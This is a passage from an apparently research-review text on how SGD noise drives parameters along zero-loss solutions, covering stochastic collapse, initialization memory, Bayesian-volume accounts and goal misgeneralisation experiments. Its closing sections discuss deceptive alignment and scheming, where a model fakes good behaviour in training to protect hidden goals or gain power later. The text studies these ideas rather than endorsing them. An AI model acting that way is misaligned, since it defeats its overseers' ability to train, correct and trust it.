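Zhang and colleagues proved a similar alignment for linear networks in which both layers learn. After label noise has shrunk the first-layer weights, the hidden units turn towards the true weight vector. For simplicity, their analysis of this second phase leaves out the noise. It also assumes at least 1/η² training examples. At the smallest width they allow, that is far more than the number of input features, so only one linear function fits the data. The hidden units then end up arranged differently, but the network computes the same function as any other perfect fit.

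Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or weight decay. Randomly changing the labels of 5% to 20% of the examples in each batch raised test accuracy by around 1.5%. These networks also stayed more accurate after pruning. Label noise therefore changed the learned function, but the experiment compares whole training runs, so the change could have happened before the networks fitted the data.

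### Collapse into smaller networks

Strong noise can remove hidden units altogether, even when this raises the training loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, explain this with invariant sets, which are regions of parameter space that SGD never leaves once it has entered them. Two kinds occur in many networks:

- A hidden unit has vanished when its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, all these parameters then have zero gradient and stay at zero.
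- Two units in the same layer are redundant when their weights and biases are identical. They then receive identical gradients and remain identical.

Gradient noise near an invariant set moves the weights towards it because the strength of the noise is proportional to the distance from the set. For example, suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The weight's average over many runs stays constant, but one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 0.99, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero.

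The loss may push in the opposite direction. Let θ be the distance from the set, hθ the average gradient and cθ the standard deviation of the gradient for a single example. In one dimension, the set attracts nearby parameters if

h + ηc²/(2B) > 0.

Here h is the curvature of the loss at the set. It can be negative, so that the loss falls as the parameters move away from the set. Even then, SGD with enough noise can settle there, at a saddle point or even a maximum of the training loss. Chen and colleagues simulated a one-parameter loss with a maximum at zero, and the parameter collapsed to zero once the noise passed the predicted threshold.

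For the product model uv with target 1, label noise causes collapse to (0, 0) only if ηs² is greater than about 2. With η = 0.05, the random label errors would have to be more than six times as large as the target. The earlier examples used s = 0.2, far below this threshold. Minibatch noise can cause collapse only before the network fits the data exactly, or on data it cannot fit.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU units with GELU, a smooth alternative that lacks the rescaling symmetry. In several layers, they found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights were also nearly identical within each cluster. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. Changes in batch size had more complicated effects, which the ratio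 η/B does not explain.

They also tested whether collapse could explain why a long period at a high learning rate improves accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps. But the longer they waited before lowering the rate to 0.01, the higher the final test accuracy was and the fewer distinct units remained. So noise was still changing the networks in a way that affected their later predictions. The experiment does not show that collapse caused the improvement, because a longer period at a high learning rate can change other properties too.

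Collapse is hard to undo. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a related result that SGD noise cannot raise the rank of the weight matrices in deep linear networks. Isotropic noise has some chance of raising it.

### Points where SGD gets stuck

Drift can also stop before it reaches the simplest solution. The Alignment Forum study *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows this with models that output Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in two parameters. The targets are random noise, so the best output is zero for every input. No parameters fit these targets exactly, so minibatch noise persists and acts much like label noise.

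In one model, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, and every point on the line w₁ = 0 gives the best function. SGD zigzagged along this line towards the origin, slowing down as it approached. On the line, the gradient of Q is (w₂², 0), so the sharpness is proportional to w₂⁴. The drift formula then gives a drift towards the origin proportional to w₂³, which explains the slowing.

In another model, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁². The gradient of Q is zero everywhere on the line, so parameters there receive no kicks and cannot start to drift. In the simulation, SGD came close to the line and then stayed at a nearly constant distance from the origin, although no barrier blocked the way.

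Both models compute the same function all along the line, so getting stuck did not affect their predictions. The result matters more for a Bayesian account of training. Singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models with such degenerate solutions, predicts that with enough data the probability will concentrate at the origin in both models, but SGD did not behave this way in the second. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose that if SGD settles into a stable distribution locally, that distribution resembles a Bayesian one adjusted for how accessible different parameter settings are.

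### When the simpler solution is worse

A preference for few features does harm if many features matter. In the two-feature example, suppose the true rule is b = (1, ½), so the correct answer for (1, 0) is 1. Gradient descent without noise predicts 0.44. Label noise raises the prediction to the correct value after about 10,000 steps, then keeps raising it towards 2. Weight decay instead moves the prediction towards 0. If either drift runs to completion, the prediction ends further from the correct value than it would without drift, and the training loss can't be used to decide when to stop.

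Too much noise can erase useful features as well as irrelevant ones. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that above a second, higher noise level, all the weights in their model shrink to zero, so the model predicts zero for every input. One remedy is to use label noise only for a limited time. In an experiment in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021), label noise during the first 1,000 steps helped to recover a sparse rule, but according to the paper, too much label noise can slow or prevent convergence.

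Stochastic collapse can discard weak patterns in the same way. Chen and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network that learns from the noisy outputs of a simpler one. Under their assumptions, the data split into independent patterns of different strengths, and SGD never learns a pattern whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where ζ measures the gradient noise. In their simulations, discarding the weak patterns improved the test loss because those patterns came mostly from random errors in the data. But SGD would also discard a real pattern if its strength were below the threshold. Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, but the closer a pattern's weights have come to zero, the longer the network takes to learn it.

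A simpler network may also be less able to learn something new. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) links this loss of plasticity to the attraction towards identical units. Identical units receive identical gradients, so further training cannot give them different roles unless something else separates them first.

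## Does training forget where it started?

If drift decides which solution training ends on, networks that start at different perfect fits should end up alike. With label noise, they largely do. Image classifiers that start at perfect fits with poor test accuracy recover almost completely. With a low learning rate and no added noise, differences between starting points persist for thousands of epochs. Standard training recipes remove the effect of the starting weights' scale, but weight decay could explain this without noise. Drift may matter little, because SGD already finds each solution about as often as randomly drawn parameters would.

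### Recovering from bad solutions

Damian and colleagues ran a direct test alongside their theorem on label noise. They prepared two ResNet-18 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 but performed badly on new images. They trained one by full-batch gradient descent, and it reached 76% test accuracy. For the other, they copied every training image ten times, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy, and gave each of the resulting 500,000 images a random label. Once the network had memorised these labels, they trained it on the true ones. It fitted those too, but its test accuracy was only 48%.

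The final stage of this preparation used label smoothing, which replaces each label with a fixed mixture of classes. The smoothed loss equals the average loss under random label flips, so switching to random flips added noise without changing the expected loss. At an exact minimum of the smoothed loss, the gradient of every minibatch is zero, so ordinary SGD would stay there.

They then trained both networks for 1,000 epochs with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. They used no weight decay or data augmentation. The learning rate rose for 300 epochs and then stayed constant. The baseline was ordinary minibatch SGD from random weights. The network that started at 76% reached the baseline's test accuracy, and the one that started at 48% came within 1% of it. In both networks, test accuracy rose as sharpness fell. Higher learning rates strengthened the effect, as the theory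 predicts.

The experiment used no weight decay, so it is stronger evidence for noise-driven drift than most experiments on real networks. But a high learning rate η can also push parameters away from a sharp solution without any noise, because gradient descent cannot settle where the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. The baseline started from random weights, so it doesn't separate this effect from that of label noise. A run from the 48% solution with the same learning rates but no label flips would separate them. The recovered networks matched the baseline's accuracy, but they may not have made the same predictions.

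### Memory of the starting scale

Most training starts from random weights, and the practitioner chooses their typical size, or scale. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice still affects test accuracy after training. For each scale, they averaged test accuracy over ten random seeds. They defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages.

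The main experiment trained 6,250 ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, using 25 starting scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes. The largest scale was 25 times the smallest. Each network trained for 300 epochs with a learning rate that decayed from 0.001, and the evaluation used the version with the lowest validation loss.

With plain SGD and batches of 128, average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points (computed before rounding). Momentum barely helped at this batch size. Under the same conditions, the spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its small spread.

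Training for longer with SGD did not remove the spread. After 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, it was still about 26 points with batches of 128. With batches of 16 it was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. These longer runs used only one seed per setting, but the remaining spread was very large.

Part of the effect probably comes from batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values across the batch. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 25 leaves its output almost unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Since the weights are also 25 times larger, the relative change per step is 625 times smaller. A larger starting scale therefore acts much like a lower learning rate. This is consistent with SGD taking several times as many epochs to fit the data from the largest scale as from the smallest.

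### Three clocks

To explain why more epochs did so little, Das and colleagues replace the number of epochs with three sums over the steps of training:

- for minibatch noise, T_noise = (1/B) Σₖ ηₖ²
- for weight decay of strength λ, T_decay = λ Σₖ ηₖ
- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, T_adapt = Σₖ ηₖ

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k and B is the batch size. Each sum measures how far one mechanism could have moved the parameters.

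The noise clock measures time in the natural units of drift. In the product model, label noise with standard deviation s shrinks the imbalance u² − v² by a fraction of about η²s²/B per step. Over a whole run, the imbalance therefore shrinks by a factor of

exp(−s² T_noise).

For K steps at a constant learning rate η and batch size B, T_noise is Kη²/B, which is Li and colleagues' slow time divided by B. The corresponding factor for weight decay is exp(−2T_decay).

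Das and colleagues extend the calculation to linear networks of any depth. Gradient flow preserves an imbalance between each pair of neighbouring layers, and minibatch noise changes it by an amount of order η²/B per step. The calculation gives the size of this change but not its sign, so it does not prove that the imbalance always shrinks. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

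The clocks do organise the results for plain SGD without weight decay. The values below take account of the decay of the learning rate in the 300-epoch runs:

| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Epochs | T_noise | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0003 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.018 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.028 | 23.8 |
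| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 177 | 4.5 |

The spread stays above 20 points until T_noise passes 1, and then drops. With batches of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.001, T_noise would take about 410,000 epochs to reach 1. The total learning rate, Σηₖ, does not explain the pattern. The 5,000-epoch run with batches of 16 had about three times the total learning rate of the 300-epoch run at 0.01, but its spread was more than twice as large.

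It is less clear that minibatch noise is responsible. Ranking these runs by the sum of squared learning rates gives nearly the same order whether or not the sum is divided by batch size, and full-batch gradient descent also changes the imbalance at order η². Das and colleagues illustrate the full-batch effect with the loss (ab − 1)², starting from a = 1 and b = 6. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 left the imbalance near its starting value of −35, while a rate of 0.04 brought it to about −3 within 20 steps. At the higher rate, the sharp solutions near the start are unstable, so the parameters overshoot until they reach a flatter one.

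The noise clock also takes the strength of the noise as given, but minibatch noise fades as a network approaches a perfect fit. In the same two-parameter model, SGD brought the imbalance to about zero, but the noise never faded because the minibatches had conflicting targets (0, 1 and 2) that no parameters could all fit. A ResNet that fits all its training images does not have this permanent source of noise.

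Weight decay removed the effect of scale more completely. With batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 gave T_decay = 0.47 and a spread of 17.4 points. Raising the weight decay to 0.005 increased T_decay to 2.4 and reduced the spread to 0.9 points. In the product model, these values of T_decay would leave 39% and less than 1% of the imbalance, respectively.

The standard recipe for ResNets combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and data augmentation. With batches of 128, it gave a test accuracy of 94.2% at both the smallest and the largest starting scale, the only two tested. But momentum multiplies the effect of this kind of weight decay by ten, which brings T_decay to about 16, more than enough to erase the starting scale without noise.

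### When Adam removes the difference

Das and colleagues attribute Adam's small spread at large batch sizes to movement after the network has fitted the data. Their own measurements suggest that most of the difference had gone by then. With batches of 128, validation accuracy at the smallest and largest scales was as follows:

| Optimiser | When the network first fitted the data | At the evaluated version |
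|---|---|---|
| SGD | 81.7% and 59.5% | 85.6% and 58.7% |
| Adam | 83.3% and 79.9% | 87.2% and 85.1% |

When they first fit the training data, Adam's two networks were already within 3.4 points of each other, while SGD's were 22.2 points apart. Later training improved both of Adam's networks but reduced the difference by only 1.3 points, so drift after interpolation cannot explain most of Adam's advantage. With batches of 64 or fewer, the version evaluated was usually from before the network had fitted the data.

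Adam's drift is consistent with this timing. Adam's separate step sizes for each parameter break the cancellation that preserves the imbalance under gradient flow, so the imbalance can change at order η per step, but this change is proportional to the gradient. In the two-parameter model, full-batch Adam moved the imbalance only from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished. With conflicting targets, the imbalance reached about zero. When the gradients average to zero, however, their first-order effects largely cancel, leaving the drift over about 1/η² steps that the slow equation for Adam describes.

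These results only concern whether training forgets the starting scale. A spread of zero means that average test accuracy no longer depends on that scale, but two networks with 94.2% accuracy can still misclassify different images or respond differently to unusual ones. Initialization memory averages over seeds before comparing scales, so it also does not measure differences between networks that start at the same scale, including any differences in the goals they might learn.

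### Hopping between valleys, then freezing

SGD can also move between solutions before it fits the data. Yang and colleagues found that it hops between valleys of the loss early in training. In their main experiment, they trained a multilayer network on MNIST, saved it at many points, and continued from each one with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each copy settled into the valley it was already in.

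The similarity of two finished copies was the number of test errors they shared, divided by the number of test images that at least one of them got wrong. Unlike a direct comparison of weights, this measure does not depend on the order of the hidden units.

Copies of the network made early in training ended at different solutions. Later copies ended at flatter solutions with lower test loss, up to a point after which all copies made similar errors. Yang and colleagues call this point the freezing time. In most settings, it came no later than when the network first reached perfect training accuracy.

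They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. Stronger noise delayed freezing, even after they adjusted for the longer steps at higher learning rates. Test accuracy varied only slightly.

A model with two valleys of equal depth explains why this delay favours flatter solutions. The noise in each valley is proportional to its curvature, so the parameters escape the sharper valley more easily. As training proceeds, the barrier between the valleys rises and both become flatter, until crossings stop. Suppose one valley has half the curvature of the other, and the barrier is three times the typical noise energy in the sharper valley and six times that in the flatter one. If crossings continue long enough at this stage, the parameters spend about 97% of their time in the flatter valley. Doubling the noise lowers this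 to about 86%, because the parameters then escape the flatter valley more easily too. But stronger noise also lets crossings continue until the barrier is higher, which strengthens the preference for the flatter valley. In the model, this second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes the parameters more likely to end up in the flatter valley.

Hopping crosses a region of higher loss and mostly ends before interpolation. Drift stays close to one set of solutions and can continue after interpolation, even once freezing has stopped the hops. In the MNIST experiment, copies taken after freezing made similar errors, so any later drift had little effect on predictions. The theory predicts this when minibatch noise fades.

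The valleys may be connected within the zero-loss set. Yang and colleagues found barriers on straight lines between solutions, but a curved path might avoid them. Entropic barriers could still make such a path hard to follow.

In this experiment, noise also didn't bring the runs to the same final weights. All 20 runs in each setting started with the same weights, and stronger noise left them further apart at the end. If noise erases the influence of the starting point while a network is still hopping, the random order of the minibatches can matter more instead.

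### Solutions in proportion to their volume

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, defend an account that does not require drift. Suppose someone draws a network's parameters at random many times and keeps only the draws that fit the training data. Functions that many parameter settings compute will appear often, and functions that few settings compute will appear rarely. Write P(f) for the probability that random parameters compute the function f, and P(S) for the probability that they fit the training set S. Among the draws that fit, f then appears with probability

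P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

The Bayesian posterior probability of a function f is proportional to the volume of parameter settings that compute f, weighted by how likely each setting is in the random draw. According to the volume account, SGD finds each function with roughly this probability.

Gradient descent without noise can give exactly the same distribution of solutions as conditioning the random starting weights on fitting the training data. Suppose a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 1, and both starting weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Gradient descent changes the sum of the weights to 1 but leaves their difference unchanged. Conditioning on a sum of 1 also leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged, because the sum and difference are independent. If the starting weights have a standard deviation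 of 1, the trained model's prediction for the input (1, 0) has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.7 across random starts.

Mingard and colleagues tested the account on real networks trained on small tasks. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. They trained the network from a million random starts, usually stopping at the first epoch without training errors. To estimate the posterior, they drew another million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide random networks.

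The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the outcomes for both SGD and the posterior. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Correlations were similar with other optimisers, with convolutional networks for clothing images, and with a recurrent network for film reviews.

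These networks therefore generalised well when they first fitted the data, before they had time to drift along the zero-loss set. This is good evidence that drift is not needed for generalisation on such tasks, but weaker evidence about which of two particular solutions training will reach. A tenfold error is small when probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, but it could reverse the order of two plausible solutions. Mingard and colleagues treat the learning rate, batch size and optimiser as sources of second-order differences.

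The volume and drift accounts differ most clearly in what they predict after training first fits the data. In the two-weight model, the volume account predicts that runs will stay spread across the solutions permanently. Weight decay would instead bring every run close to (½, ½), while label noise would cause no drift because the sharpness is constant. In Damian and colleagues' experiment, label noise moved networks from solutions with 76% and 48% accuracy to much better ones. The volume account doesn't cover those deliberately chosen starting points, but it also doesn't explain the recovery unless the noise makes training sample solutions by volume.

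The results of Das and colleagues also show that volume alone cannot predict the outcome of SGD at low learning rates. In a batch-normalised network, the scale of the random weights has little effect on which labels the network assigns, so the posterior should be nearly the same at every scale. Yet the test accuracy of networks trained with low-learning-rate SGD differed greatly from one scale to another.

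Das and colleagues go further and argue that what matters in practice is regularisation during training, not a preference for simple functions in random networks. Their results support this for networks that start with large weights. But when the weights started at the smallest scale, SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16 reached 88.1% test accuracy with little noise and no weight decay. A good starting scale can therefore remove the need to erase the effect of the starting point.

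A sharper test would record how often each function appears at the first perfect fit, then continue training and check whether those frequencies change. Mingard and colleagues came close when they trained networks with Adagrad, an adaptive optimiser, for 64 epochs beyond the first perfect fit, and the functions still matched the posterior well. But for plain SGD at their default settings, 64 extra epochs would add only about 0.06 to T_noise, and the noise would already be fading. A test of drift would need label noise and a much longer run.

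## Does the drift decide which goal a network learns?

No experiment has shown that drift determines which goal a network learns when several fit the training data equally well. Drift could do this only if five conditions held at once, and researchers have tested most of them only separately, in networks with nothing resembling a goal. In the closest experiment, agents trained by the same procedure came to prefer different objects, so the procedure did not lead every run to the same goal. Alignment researchers disagree about how much the course of training matters, and drift is relevant to their arguments even where they do not discuss it.

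### Five conditions

Suppose two networks fit the same fixed targets, one with the intended goal and the other with a different training-consistent goal. Drift can turn one into the other only if all of the following hold:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Both solutions lie on one connected piece of the zero-loss set | Theorems for very wide networks and low-loss paths between ordinary ones, but no test on networks with different goals |
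| Noise persists on the set | True for label noise and unpredictable targets, false for minibatch noise at an exact fit |
| The implicit regulariser differs between the goals | True in small models with two input features, unknown for goals |
| Training lasts long enough | True in some experiments with label noise, doubtful for ordinary minibatch noise |
| The training objective stays fixed meanwhile | Assumed in the theorems, often false for large models, which train in several stages |

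Nguyen's theorems show that all perfect fits of a wide enough network are connected, whatever they compute on other inputs, so solutions with different goals are connected too. But drift can move the parameters from one solution to another only along a path where the regulariser keeps falling, because the parameters stop at a local minimum.

The child who learned to cross the road illustrates the condition on the regulariser. Let x₁ and x₂ be the signal strengths for a green light and a crossing adult. The model outputs b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where each weight b is a product of two parameters of equal size, and the target is 1 whenever both signals are present. If both signals have strength 1, the sharpness is 2 for the light rule, the adult rule and every mixture of the two, so label noise causes no drift towards either rule. If the adult signal has strength 1.2, the sharpness is 2 for the light rule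 and 2.4 for the adult rule, so the parameters drift towards the light rule. If the adult signal has strength 0.8, they drift towards the adult rule.

Which rule the network learns thus depends on how strongly it represents each signal, not on which rule the trainer intended. Weight decay, which works without noise, would reverse the outcome, as in the earlier two-feature example.

The same model can be used to estimate how long the drift takes. Suppose the adult signal has strength 1.2 and each signal initially supplies half of the output. With a learning rate of η = 0.05 and s = 0.2, the light's share rises to 90% in about 96,000 steps under the limiting equation of Li and colleagues. With η = 0.005, it takes 9.6 million steps.

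### Agents that differ only in their random seed

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes agents that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape. To study this behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

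They could do this because they simplified the task. Their mazes were 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. They measured each agent's capability as the average number of steps it took to reach an object, and its preference as the share of episodes in which it reached a given object first. Trained agents took 4 steps on average, while a randomly moving agent took 96. An agent heading for a line also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

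They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, changing only the random seed. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the choice was between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained capable. So the same training procedure produced capable agents with opposite preferences.

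The likely cause is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The agents that most preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation, so the choice of channel explains much of the behaviour but not all.

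Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

If drift had been strong and had led to a single lowest point, all these agents should have ended with similar preferences. They didn't, perhaps because the drift was too slow, the solutions were disconnected, or the regulariser didn't distinguish between the channels. The last explanation is plausible for the black backgrounds, where the yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels. The first 100 agents are better evidence against strong drift, because their preferences differed even though their textured backgrounds were spread unevenly over the channels.

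The experiment cannot isolate the effect of noise late in training. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, and nobody varied the noise after the agents had mastered the task. Reinforcement learning also has no fixed zero-loss set, because an agent collects its own training data and the loss changes whenever its behaviour does. The nearest counterpart is the set of parameters that earn the highest possible reward, but the theorems about fixed targets don't apply to it directly.

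### When the objective changes

The condition that the objective stays fixed does not hold when training has several stages, as it does for current language models. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case by training agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes, then retraining copies to reach another object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, at 3 million steps per stage. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

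The preferences were largely consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. In that case, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

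Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. In a simple version, training on an object moves the weights the shortest distance that brings the object's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and all weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 1 each. A red ring then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. The final weights are 1.5 for red, 1 for cross and 0.5 for ring. If training starts with the red ring instead, ring ends with 1 and cross with 0.5.

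They fitted a fuller version, with 57 adjustable parameters, to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than a version that used only the last stage, so earlier training clearly mattered. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full one, so the order explained only a small part of the variation.

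In a linear model, gradient descent without noise also follows the shortest-route rule, changing only what the new target requires. Drift may still have been present, because label noise need not erase an unused preference. If no cross appears in the second stage, the noise does not move parameters that respond only to crosses, though weight decay would shrink them given enough time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that goals can outlast a change of objective than evidence about noise. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so they could not separate the effect of the sequence from that of the seed.

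### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the noise after a network fits its data and then measured which goal the network learned. The closest one varied the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with an easy cue that usually matches the correct answer. In one data set, each image shows two digits. The left digit is the correct answer, and the brighter right digit usually agrees with it. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the left digit.

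In 2.5% of the training images, the bright digit indicated the wrong answer. A network that used only that digit could not fit the data perfectly, so the ordinary loss was already lower for one that used the left digit. Barsbey and colleagues attribute much of the effect to confident mistakes on such images. The learning rate also differed from the start of training, not just after the networks had fitted the data.

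Other work on learned goals changes the objective instead of the noise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises its average reward, but not when training approximately minimises its largest regret across environments. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward in an environment. Because the second objective rules out the wrong goal, drift has less influence on which goal the agent learns.

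A direct test could use recorded decisions that two rules explain equally well. A researcher would train many networks to imitate the decisions, copy each network when it first fits them perfectly, and continue training the copies at the same learning rate, some with label noise and some without. The researcher would then test each copy on inputs where the rules disagree to see which rule it follows. If the drift determines the rule, the copies trained with label noise should converge on one rule from different starting points, while the others should keep the rule they had. Leaving out weight decay would remove the main alternative explanation.

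### Path dependence

Alignment researchers discuss the same question in terms of path dependence, which is how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares two extremes. When path dependence is high, different runs produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals. When it is low, similar training procedures all produce the same simple solution. Hubinger suggests that in that case training may be able to reach the whole manifold of minimal-loss solutions and settle on the simplest. Drift would be one way of moving through that manifold, although Hubinger does not make this argument.

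Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and that some reinforcement learning runs succeed or fail by chance. Hubinger cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence, and leans slightly towards this view. But these two pieces of evidence support different mechanisms. Where weight decay causes grokking, the parameters keep moving after the first perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues found that training closely matched random sampling at the first perfect fit, before drift could have had much effect.

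In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) objects that path dependence, as Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar use the term, combines questions that may have different answers. These include whether a new random start would change the result, whether a slightly different training setup would, and whether it matters that SGD must build a model step by step instead of jumping to a finished one.

These questions can have different answers. If strong drift led every run to the same lowest point, the random start would not affect where training ended, but the setup still would, because label noise, weight decay and Adam can each lead to a different point. With strong diffusion, the endpoint would not depend on the starting point, but random noise would still make runs end in different places.

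### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training only because doing so serves a different goal later. He argues that under high path dependence, early training gives a model rough proxies for the intended goal, such as moving right when the coin is always on the right. Perfecting these proxies brings diminishing returns, so the model would probably learn how its training works before they are perfect. Gradient descent could then improve performance with one small change that turns the proxies into long-term goals. A model with such goals would have a reason to do whatever training rewards until it could pursue them freely.

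From then on, the content of the goal no longer affects performance, because the model behaves the same way in training whether its goal is gold coins or stamps. Hubinger concludes that gradient descent stops changing the goal, except for updates due to regularisation. Drift would count as one of these updates, which could add up to a large change if training continued for long enough.

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares finished models by simplicity and speed. An aligned model must specify the intended goal, which may be complicated, while a deceptive one can have any simple long-term goal. Simplicity therefore favours deception, but speed counts against it because a deceptive model must also work out what training rewards. In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk disputes the simplicity argument, saying that a deceptive model also needs a full representation of the training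 objective, so an aligned model could use the same representation as its goal with little added complexity.

Label noise lowers sharpness, which is a different quantity from simplicity or speed. Wen and colleagues found that networks that memorised the data could be as flat as networks that followed the rule, so a preference for flatness can't be assumed to be a preference for simplicity. Even if drift always reached the flattest solution, predicting which goal a network learns would still require knowing how flat the solutions for each goal are.

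In another comment on the talk, David Johnston suggested that there should be some assumption that, taken to an extreme, turns the path-dependent analysis into the other one. Hubinger replied that this was presumably path dependence itself. The strength of drift is a more specific candidate. Without drift, a model keeps the goal it had when it first fitted the data, but with enough drift towards a single point, its final goal no longer depends on that earlier one.

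### Could a hidden goal float?

Carlsmith discusses something close to drift in schemers, which Carlsmith defines as models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer that wants to make paperclips would behave the same way in training if it wanted to make staples, so nothing in the reward prevents SGD from replacing one goal with the other. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the observation that the goal might then "float around" among goals that motivate scheming, or that regularisation might move it.

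These two possibilities correspond to diffusion and drift. Random floating requires noise along the zero-loss set. The limiting equation for label noise has no noise in those directions, so the goal would change only if the regulariser differed between paperclips and staples. Isotropic noise could make the goal wander even if the regulariser were the same for both. This comparison extends the theory well beyond the small networks that researchers have tested, and it assumes that a model can change its goal without losing performance along the way.

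One reason for a model to scheme is to protect its goal from further training by faking good behaviour. That reason disappears if drift will change the goal anyway. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip maximiser that expected to become a staple maximiser would not bother to fake good behaviour, unless it could cooperate with its successors.

Goals may also change for a reason other than drift. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts their brain to make them better at it. The altruist might well come to love bricks, because the habits that make someone good at a task are hard to separate from what that person values. In a network, the ordinary gradient could cause this kind of change as long as performance was still improving.

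Carlsmith considers the view that networks have so many parameters that SGD can generally find a path from one model to another it "prefers". Carlsmith replies that evolution also works in a space of many dimensions, yet seems to have great difficulty producing wheels. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and that scheming is more likely if it does. Drift makes the opposing view concrete, since the solutions SGD "prefers" are then those with a lower regulariser. Connectivity theorems show that a path between solutions exists, but not that the regulariser keeps falling along it.

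### Selection by behaviour

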